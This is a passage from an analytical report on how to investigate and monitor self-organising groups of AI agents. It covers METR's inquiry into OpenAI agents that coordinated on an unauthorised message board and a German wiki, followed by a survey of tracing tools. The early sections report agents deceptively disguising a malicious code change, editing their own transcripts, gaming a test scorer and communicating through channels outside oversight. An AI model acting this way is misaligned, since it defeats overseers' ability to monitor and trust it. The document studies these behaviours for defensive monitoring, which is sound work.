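The analysts made some serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent used a harmless-looking description to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, an analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might even have been too critical, because other agents on the board had approved the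 change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had altered passages in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. Software resets had erased an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after discovering the board. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

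OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and later ones in which agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

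Critics objected that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation can redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. They also complained that the scope was too narrow, that the team was too small and that the team had used one of the models involved to do the analysis.

METR replies to some of this in the report. It took no payment apart from the credits, and states that the report notes any removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. It concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. But it stands by its main findings and notes that OpenAI provided more data when asked.

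The message tracing partly supports this defence, because it exposed the gap in the first transcripts and OpenAI then filled most of it. It doesn't resolve the complaint about scope, because a sample of messages from one board in one week can't show what happened elsewhere or at other times.

### A wiki studied from outside

The outside researchers had no agreement with OpenAI and did not need one. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which they published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were taking a timed test that required them to look up information on the web over several rounds. OpenAI had not meant them to write to websites, but they found a way and used the wiki to share questions, answers and advice.

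The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened.

Almost the whole record is public, so others could analyse it immediately. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied the 1,201 account names used to write on pages about the test questions. The median account was active for only two hours, but its posts stayed readable for much longer, so later agents could pick up habits from agents that were no longer active.

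De Marzo and colleagues looked at where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their messages. In all three cases, an agent's chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. For example, if a page took up a fifth of the last 100 lines in the wiki's list of recent edits, the next agent to add to an existing page had about a one-in-five chance of choosing it.

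They attribute this to copying, but the way questions were assigned could also explain the choice of page. Agents received the same questions in batches. If a fifth of the agents active at a given time were working on one topic, its page would fill about a fifth of the list, and about a fifth of the newcomers would need that page even if none copied anybody.

The evidence about names is better. Agents built names from pieces such as Open, Research, Helper and Scout. When 20% of the last 30 names contained Scout, about 20% of newcomers used it. In a simulation, each newcomer combined three pieces, copying each one from a recent name 93% of the time and inventing it otherwise. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the real record. The match is close partly because De Marzo and colleagues chose the rate of invention to fit the number of different pieces and the count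 for the most popular one. But the simulation also reproduced the overall pattern of common and rare pieces.

Wording followed a similar rule. Some agents wrote R4 for the fourth round of the test and others wrote #4. If ρ is the share of R4 among earlier uses on a page, the probability that the next agent writes R4 is

P(R4) = a + (1 − a − b)ρ.

Here a is the probability that an agent writes R4 on a page that contains only #4, and b is the probability that it writes #4 on a page that contains only R4. The estimates for terms invented on the wiki are close to a = 0.05 and b = 0.04. With those values, an agent on a page with 80% R4 would write R4 about 78% of the time.

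In the 348 cases where the majority on the page differed from the majority in other agents' recent uses, the agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, individual pages became fairly consistent but differed from each other.

A shared habit on such a wiki may therefore come from whichever agent wrote on the page first, without anybody having given an order. De Marzo and colleagues warn that outsiders could steer such a group by posting before the others arrive. Their evidence is a correlation, since nobody assigned agents to pages at random and the record doesn't show what the agents read.

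The outside researchers also had no way to measure how much they were missing. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites and said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original study. The investigators inside OpenAI had traced a sample of messages back to a known set of agents, but the outside researchers could not do this without transcripts.

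### Identity, roles and motives

The two studies had very different material to work with.

| | Message board, from inside | Wiki, from outside |
|---|---|---|
| What agents wrote | over 70,000 messages and files | about 18,000 posts |
| What agents read | in the transcripts | unknown, apart from what was visible |
| Agents' reasoning | in about 1,300 transcripts | none |
| Times of actions | partly estimated | logged for each edit |
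| What others can check | published excerpts and summaries | almost the whole record |

The inside study had much better evidence of the agents' identities, because the transcripts linked names on the board to individual agents and showed which model each agent ran on. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The outside researchers had to infer who ran the wiki agents. Many of the agents had names that mentioned OpenAI, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Neither fact is proof, because anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many other customers. But together with the visits from OpenAI's addresses just before the activity stopped, they make a strong case that OpenAI ran the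 agents.

The number of agents that used the wiki is harder to establish. Simon reports more than 3,700 names, while De Marzo and colleagues count 3,099 in the public data. Neither figure is a count of agents, because an agent could change its name and several could use the same one. The outside researchers believe that the wiki agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. One reason, according to Fortune, is that only the wiki agents had permission to access the web.

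The inside study also found a hierarchy, whereas Simon notes that the sources on the wiki don't document any roles. The groups may really have differed. Most wiki accounts were active for a few hours at most, while some agents on the message board ran for days and had time to build a following. But the difference could also come from gaps in the records, since an agent may act on a suggestion without posting a reply.

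An agent's name is poor evidence of its role. Some wiki agents had "Scout" or "Coord" in their names, but this doesn't establish a division of labour, because agents readily copied pieces of names and a "Coord" may never have coordinated anything. A name can also hide a role. "PHASEONE" confused the investigators because it looked like the title of a project but belonged to a coordinator.

The agents' motives are the hardest to establish. On the wiki, the posts show that agents were helping each other with the test. The researchers could not tell whether the test was part of training or evaluation, and they say the agents' reasoning would probably have revealed much more about their strategy.

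In the message board investigation, the agents' reasoning explained why they kept looking for ways to cheat after finding, within hours, a way to work out the flag for any task. Their messages alone would not have explained this. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their organisation existed to get around this expected check. METR understands that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

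According to Simon, this mistake persisted because agents confirmed it to each other without new evidence. Signed messages could not have helped, because a signature shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is true.

Simon also cautions that an agent's description of its own reasons may not match the process that produced its behaviour. One agent wrote that an experiment would be "altruistic" because only others would benefit. This shows that the agent noted the disadvantage to itself, but not that concern for others caused it to act.

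A direct test would be to rerun the agents with one change, such as telling them at the start how the scorer worked. If most then submitted their flags and stopped, that would be good evidence that the mistaken expectation had driven the later projects. The investigators could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and blocked access even for its own researchers.

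## Tools for recording and displaying organisational structure

METR's investigators had to work out afterwards who had written and read each message. A tool that ran alongside the agents could record this as it happened. Developers have built tools for watching groups of agents since the 1990s, but most display a structure that somebody designed, or follow a small team through one task. They help less with an organisation that formed by itself.

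### What a tool has to record

To trace who directs whom and by what rules, a tool has to meet seven requirements.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A permanent identity for each agent | An agent that changes its name looks like two, and two that share a name look like one |
| The writer and all readers of each message | Nobody can tell who could have influenced whom |
| Causal order | A reply can appear to come before the request |
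| A graph of assignments with start and end times | Hierarchies from different days merge into one that never existed |
| Detection of roles and norms | The graph shows who works for whom, but not by what rules |
| A check on completeness | Investigators mistake gaps in the record for facts about the group |
| Records that agents cannot edit | An agent can remove or change the evidence of what it did |

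Recording which agents read a message is harder than recording which agent wrote it. Software can log that an agent opened a page, but for a language-model agent it is more useful to log when the message's text enters the model's input. That record shows that the agent could have acted on the message, though not that it did. If agents coordinate through shared files, the tool also has to record which version of a file each agent opened.

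When each agent's messages are numbered, a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing from the record. Numbering doesn't help detect messages sent through a channel the tool doesn't record, such as a public wiki. To find those, somebody has to start from a source outside the record, as METR did when it traced a random sample of the board's messages.

The software that delivers the messages can protect the record by storing it where the agents can't access it. It can also add a hash to each entry, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest one can detect the change. The hashes don't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

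### Six log lines

Suppose four agents are repairing a program's parser, the part that analyses its input. The tool draws an arrow from one agent to another when the second has read an assignment from the first.

| Line | Event | Graph so far | Graph if line 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes message 1, asking B to repair the parser | empty | empty |
| 2 | B reads message 1 | A → B | – |
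| 3 | B writes message 2, asking C to test the parser | A → B | empty |
| 4 | C reads message 2 | A → B → C | B → C |
| 5 | B writes message 3, asking D to update the manual | A → B → C | B → C |
| 6 | D reads message 3 | A → B → C, B → D | B → C, B → D |

With all six lines, the work of the other three agents traces back to A. Without line 2, A appears to have no followers and B looks like the leader. The remaining five lines contain no obvious error, because B might have started the repair without being asked. The log would still link B to A if message 2 also carried a note that B was acting on message 1, so links are worth recording in more than one way.

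The longer a chain of command is, the more likely a tool is to miss one of its links. If the tool has an independent 90% chance of recording each read, it recovers a complete five-link chain only 59% of the time.

Arrows also need an end time. If C finishes the tests and then gives B a new job, the current graph should contain C → B but no longer B → C. A graph that kept every arrow would show B and C directing each other at the same time, which never happened.

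### Early tools

Work on the problem goes back at least to 1995, when van Liedekerke and Avouris published *Debugging Multi-agent Systems*. In a patent, Nwana, Lee and Ndumu (1999), who co-wrote the ZEUS toolkit for building such systems, describe a visualiser with separate views of the messages between selected agents, the division of tasks among agents, the schedule and internal state of a single agent, and statistics about the group. An operator can also pause or stop an agent. Nwana and colleagues call this combination particularly effective for debugging, but their abstract gives no figures.

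The visualiser arranges the messages using each agent's own data about its relationships with other agents, such as its place in a hierarchy. If an agent began taking work from a new superior without updating this data, the operator would have to notice the change in the messages themselves.

Other early tools focused on what agents did. *Visualisation and Debugging of Decentralised Information Ecosystems* (Van Lengen and Jan-Thies, 2002) outlines a visualiser for DIET, a platform for decentralised applications. The visualiser lets developers inspect and manipulate an application without changing its code. ACLAnalyser, from the same decade, mined logs of agents' messages for patterns.

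*Debugging and Testing of Multi-Agent Systems using Design Artefacts* (Poutakidis, Winikoff and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that compares a running system with its design documents. These include protocols, which specify the messages that agents in certain roles may exchange, and in what order. The tool receives a copy of every message and follows each conversation through all the protocols it might belong to. Suppose a protocol lets an agent accept or refuse a request, and requires it to report the result later if it accepts. If the agent accepts and then refuses, the tool reports an error because the refusal no longer fits the protocol. The tool also works out each agent's role from the first messages and reports later messages that the wrong agent sends or receives. It warns if an expected message doesn't arrive within a set time.

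Twenty programmers tested the tool on a personal organiser with four planted bugs. Bugs 1 and 2 affected how an agent chose its plans, and bugs 3 and 4 affected the messages between agents. For each bug, ten people used the tool and ten did not, and everyone had up to an hour.

| Bug | Found the cause (with tool, without) | Fixed it (with tool, without) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 1 | 7, 0 |
| 2 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
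| 3 | 9, 6 | 8, 3 |
| 4 | 8, 0 | 6, 0 |

This is the strongest evidence for any tool in this section, because it measures whether people found and fixed faults. It does not show whether the tool helps them notice a fault, since Poutakidis and colleagues gave everybody instructions for reproducing each bug.

The tool also needs written protocols. Nobody had written any for the HOLD and VETO messages on the July board, and the agents in the two-server example exchange no messages. But once investigators discover a norm, they could write it as a protocol and search the log for violations. For each HOLD, for example, a program could check whether another agent changed the file before its owner released it.

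### Process mining

Process mining reconstructs a procedure from a log of timestamped events. Businesses use it to compare how people work with how they are supposed to work. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied it to three language-model agents that did arithmetic. A manager was supposed to delegate, a decomposer to break expressions into steps, and a calculator to use the tools for adding, multiplying and so on. The agents worked on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, in 290 runs. The researchers logged each tool call with its agent and time, and graphed how the calls depended on each other.

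In most runs, the manager used the arithmetic tools itself, although its instructions were only to delegate. The graph of tool calls therefore showed that the actual roles differed from the assigned ones. Fournier and colleagues recommend giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools. They also found that the calculator sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses when the original sum had no parentheses, because the model had added them.

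Such an analysis needs many runs. To be 95% sure of seeing a path that agents take in a proportion p of runs, a developer needs n runs such that (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> < 0.05. A path that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299 runs, slightly more than Fournier and colleagues had. The compiler team's runs cost just under $20,000 each, so 299 of them would cost almost $6 million.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) logs handoffs between agents as a separate type of event. Its example is a coffee shop with four agents, which handle orders, stock, drinks and customer service. The graph mined from 371 cases shows the order agent delegating to the stock agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times, and the stock agent handing over to the drinks agent 180 times. Comparing the log with the intended procedure also revealed skipped steps, such as the order agent not calculating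 the total.

Eighteen practitioners used the coffee shop, looked at the results and filled in a survey. Fifteen reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 13 found the results helpful or very helpful. Vu and colleagues did not measure whether the participants could find faults or make better decisions. The cases included failures that the researchers deliberately induced, so the cases don't show how often agents skip steps in real use.

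The agents in the coffee shop take turns, and Vu and colleagues leave agents that work at the same time to future research. Such agents are a problem for any method that draws an arrow whenever one event directly follows another. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses this rule to build small models of agents' behaviour, which can predict failures and stop a run early. But if two agents each make a plan and then write code, a merged log might contain plan, plan, code, code. The arrow between the two plans would suggest a connection between agents that had never been in contact.

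A developer can avoid this by mining each agent's events separately and connecting two agents only where one read the other's message. However, *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that traces rarely record such dependencies explicitly, so software has to reconstruct them.

Mining a conversation also requires turning its sentences into events. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the sessions, lists the activities and labels each turn with one of them, so differently worded requests for confirmation count as the same activity. A graph of assignments depends heavily on such labels, because labelling a request for advice as an instruction reverses who seems to be in charge.

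Process mining can also suggest norms. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) extracts constraints on behaviour from the logs of particular roles in software projects. One such constraint might be that developers merge a change only after a reviewer has approved it. Even if developers followed this rule in all 20 observed cases, they could still break it up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. The pattern also may not be a norm, since the software might block unapproved changes. An agent objecting when another broke the rule, or waiting when it could have gone ahead, would be better evidence of a norm.

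### Inferring roles and goals

*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find roles among agents that learned their behaviour by trial and error in simulations. It defines a role by the longest sequence of observations and actions that its members' histories share. In a cooking game, for example, one agent might wait, fetch, chop and hand over, while another might fetch, chop, hand over and wait. Both histories contain fetch, chop and hand over, so the agents could have the same role. The method identifies goals from situations that successful teams tend to pass through.

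It also scores how closely the agents' behaviour fits the inferred roles and goals. Soulé and colleagues calculated this score for agents that trained freely and for agents that trained with roles and goals set by the researchers. For the second group, they also measured how consistent the agents' behaviour was with the prescribed organisation.

| Simulation | Fit, free training | Fit, set roles | Consistency with set roles |
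|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Cooking | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cyber-defence | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In these results, the method could largely recover an organisation that the researchers had imposed. It is harder to test whether it can discover one that nobody designed, because there is no correct answer to compare with. The low scores after free training could mean that those agents had no clear roles, or that the method failed to find them. Analysts also have to tune the method and remove spurious roles by hand, so two analysts might find different organisations in the same data.

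### Telemetry standards

Tools can use each other's data only if agents' software records events in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes conventions for generative AI. Most of the AI-specific fields in Vu and colleagues' logs follow these conventions, and the logs use XES, a standard for process mining. According to Vu and colleagues, platforms such as LangSmith and Phoenix already track agents' costs, errors and reasoning, often in a form compatible with OpenTelemetry. But these platforms display individual runs and lack the standard activity names that process mining needs.

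Even with a common format, a tool needs a rule for deciding which model calls belong to the same agent. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), which mines an OpenTelemetry-based store, groups calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This works well if each agent has its own prompt, but 16 agents sharing one prompt would become a single point in the graph, and any assignment between them would be an arrow from that point to itself.

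Some models produce no visible reasoning to record, and others produce it only under certain settings. Vu and colleagues note that without it, an analyst can see that an agent departed from the procedure but not why.

### An interactive debugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets developers intervene in a run as well as read it. The tool records each message with its sender, recipient and time, and saves the agents' states before each new message. A developer can edit an earlier message and let the agents continue from there. An overview shows every message as a rectangle, coloured by type, sender or recipient, with a new column for each edited version of the run.

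In a first test, six people looked for errors in two failed runs of the five-agent Magentic-One team. They used the full tool for one run and a version without resets or the overview for the other. Five preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they changed anything, although the runs had only 71 and 90 messages.

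Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both of whom had changed messages near the beginning. Participants still rated the ability to reset a run 4.9 out of 5. More than half of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific. Because the models' replies vary, participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference.

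Epperson and colleagues used a system in which all messages pass through one central queue, so the tool can easily record their order. The tool would miss messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, as the July agents did on their unauthorised board. Its overview would also be hard to use with a board as busy as that one.

The table compares the current tools and the one from 2009 with the main requirements.

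| Tool | Communication it records | How it orders events | Assignments | Roles and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutakidis and colleagues | sender and recipient of each message | arrival at the monitor | only as steps in a protocol | checks those in the design |
| Fournier and colleagues | none, only tool calls | timestamps | none | shows tool use outside a role |
| Vu and colleagues | handoffs between agents | timestamps | one graph for all runs | checks a given procedure |
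| Soulé and colleagues | none, only observations and actions | simulation steps | none | infers roles and goals |
| Epperson and colleagues | sender and recipient of each message | central queue | left to the user | left to the user |

No tool in the table draws a graph of assignments that changes during a run, and none of the evaluations tested how much communication the record missed or what would happen if an agent altered it. These gaps may not matter much for small teams in a controlled setting, but METR had to deal with both in the July incident.

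### Are traces enough?

In *Beyond Tracing*, aryatafvizi argues that a trace records what happened but not why, and proposes a tool that reruns a team with some of its agents removed. The tool gives each agent a Shapley value, which is the average change in the outcome from adding that agent, across all possible orders of adding the agents.

In the tool's one published example, a team of three agents gets a historical question wrong. The summary writer has a value of 0.78, the critic 0.10 and the searcher −0.11. According to aryatafvizi, this proves that the error arose in the summary, but that claim is too strong, because a summary writer without a searcher has a different task from the one it had in the failed run.

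Shapley values also take many reruns, because each added agent doubles the number of combinations and each combination needs repeating to average out randomness. For large teams, the values would have to be estimated from a sample of the combinations. In the first round of the two-server example, each agent would have a value of 0.4 jobs, an equal share of the 40 left waiting. This divides the blame fairly but doesn't suggest how to fix the problem.

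An investigator needs a trace to find out who directed whom, even if they can rerun the team. Suppose somebody reruns the parser example without A, and B notices the broken parser and organises the same repair. A then had no effect on the outcome, but A did give B the job in the original run. The trace can't show whether B would have acted anyway, so the investigator also needs reruns to find out which relationships mattered, and can use the trace to decide which reruns are worth doing.

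Fournier and colleagues call one of their graphs causal, which can be misleading because they infer it from the times of tool calls without changing anything in the team. A developer can use the graph to find a possible cause to test, but it has the same weakness as other traces. Some tests are impossible, for example if the original run sent emails that nobody can take back.

### Imposing a structure or discovering one

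An operator could avoid much of this work by fixing the organisation in advance. The Moise+ model specifies an organisation's roles, groups, permitted communication links between agents, and the tasks each role must or may take on. In the notation of *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010), obl(ρ, m, tc) means that an agent in role ρ must carry out mission m during the period tc. A monitor can compare agents' behaviour with such rules directly. The original Moise was also meant to be flexible. Abbas and colleagues write that designers can specify all or part of the agents' social behaviour, and that agents should be able to influence how the system reorganises.

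In Soulé and colleagues' experiments, agents with set roles and goals earned 12–23% more reward than agents without them. They also broke no rules, compared with violation rates of 7–12% after free training. These results seem to favour setting roles in advance, but the absence of violations is weak evidence because the software restricted agents to the actions their roles allowed. The researchers also designed the roles to cover every observation the agents could make. In an open system, designers can't foresee every situation, and a role that forbids the right response to a new one could do harm.

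Even a fixed structure needs checking, since the manager in the arithmetic team had a clear written role and mostly didn't follow it. It makes sense to restrict what agents can do where the limits are clear, such as which tools they may use, and to use discovery methods for everything else. The written structure also helps discovery, because an analyst can look for departures from it.

Agents can also make rules openly. *For Flux Sake*, by Pitt and Hart, discusses long-lasting systems that operate by mutually agreed rules, which can themselves change. *Software Engineering and Society Engineering for Self-organising Multi-agent Systems*, by Pitt, Scott and colleagues (2025), discusses engineering a society alongside engineering its software. A book description from Imperial College London uses "planned emergence" for global properties and shared values that arise in a similar way.

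Explicit rules would make these systems easier to debug. If agents had to adopt each rule by vote, a tool could log the rule, its supporters and when it took effect. Investigators could then read the official rules instead of inferring them from behaviour, though they would still have to look for unofficial norms.

### Visibility, privacy and cost

Detailed records can expose private information about the people who use the agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent starts subagents that search in parallel. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. Anthropic reports that this monitoring helped diagnose root causes and discover unexpected behaviour, but gives no figures for how many faults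 it catches or misses.

Two of Anthropic's examples suggest the limits of monitoring subagents without recording the contents of their work. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, which a monitor could detect by counting them. In another case, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Without the contents, this looks like a sensible division of work among three subagents.

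The parser example has the same problem. A monitor that doesn't read messages can record that A wrote to B, but not whether A was giving an order or asking for advice. Software could label each message as an assignment, a question or a report before deleting the text. That would preserve the direction of authority, but nobody could check the labels later. They could be checked if the text were kept encrypted for a limited time and opened only after an alarm. But the recorded structure would have to trigger that alarm, so duplicated searches like those in Anthropic's example might never set it off.

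Complete traces also cost money to store and analyse, especially for multi-agent systems, since Anthropic's use about 15 times as many tokens as chats. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) suggests keeping a statistical sample, recording more detail when something unusual happens, and being selective about what to retain. Sampling single messages would ruin a graph of assignments, because if each message has a 10% chance of being kept, only one in 1,000 three-message chains survives intact. Keeping every message from 10% of conversations preserves one chain in ten if chains stay within a conversation, although chains on a shared message board may not.

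A better way to save money is to keep a complete record of who sent and read each message, and sample only the text. OpenAI's mathematics agents sent 2.7 million messages. If 100 agents read each message and each read took 50 bytes to record, the full record of reads would be about 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Interpreting the text, as METR's investigators had to, costs far more than storing this record.
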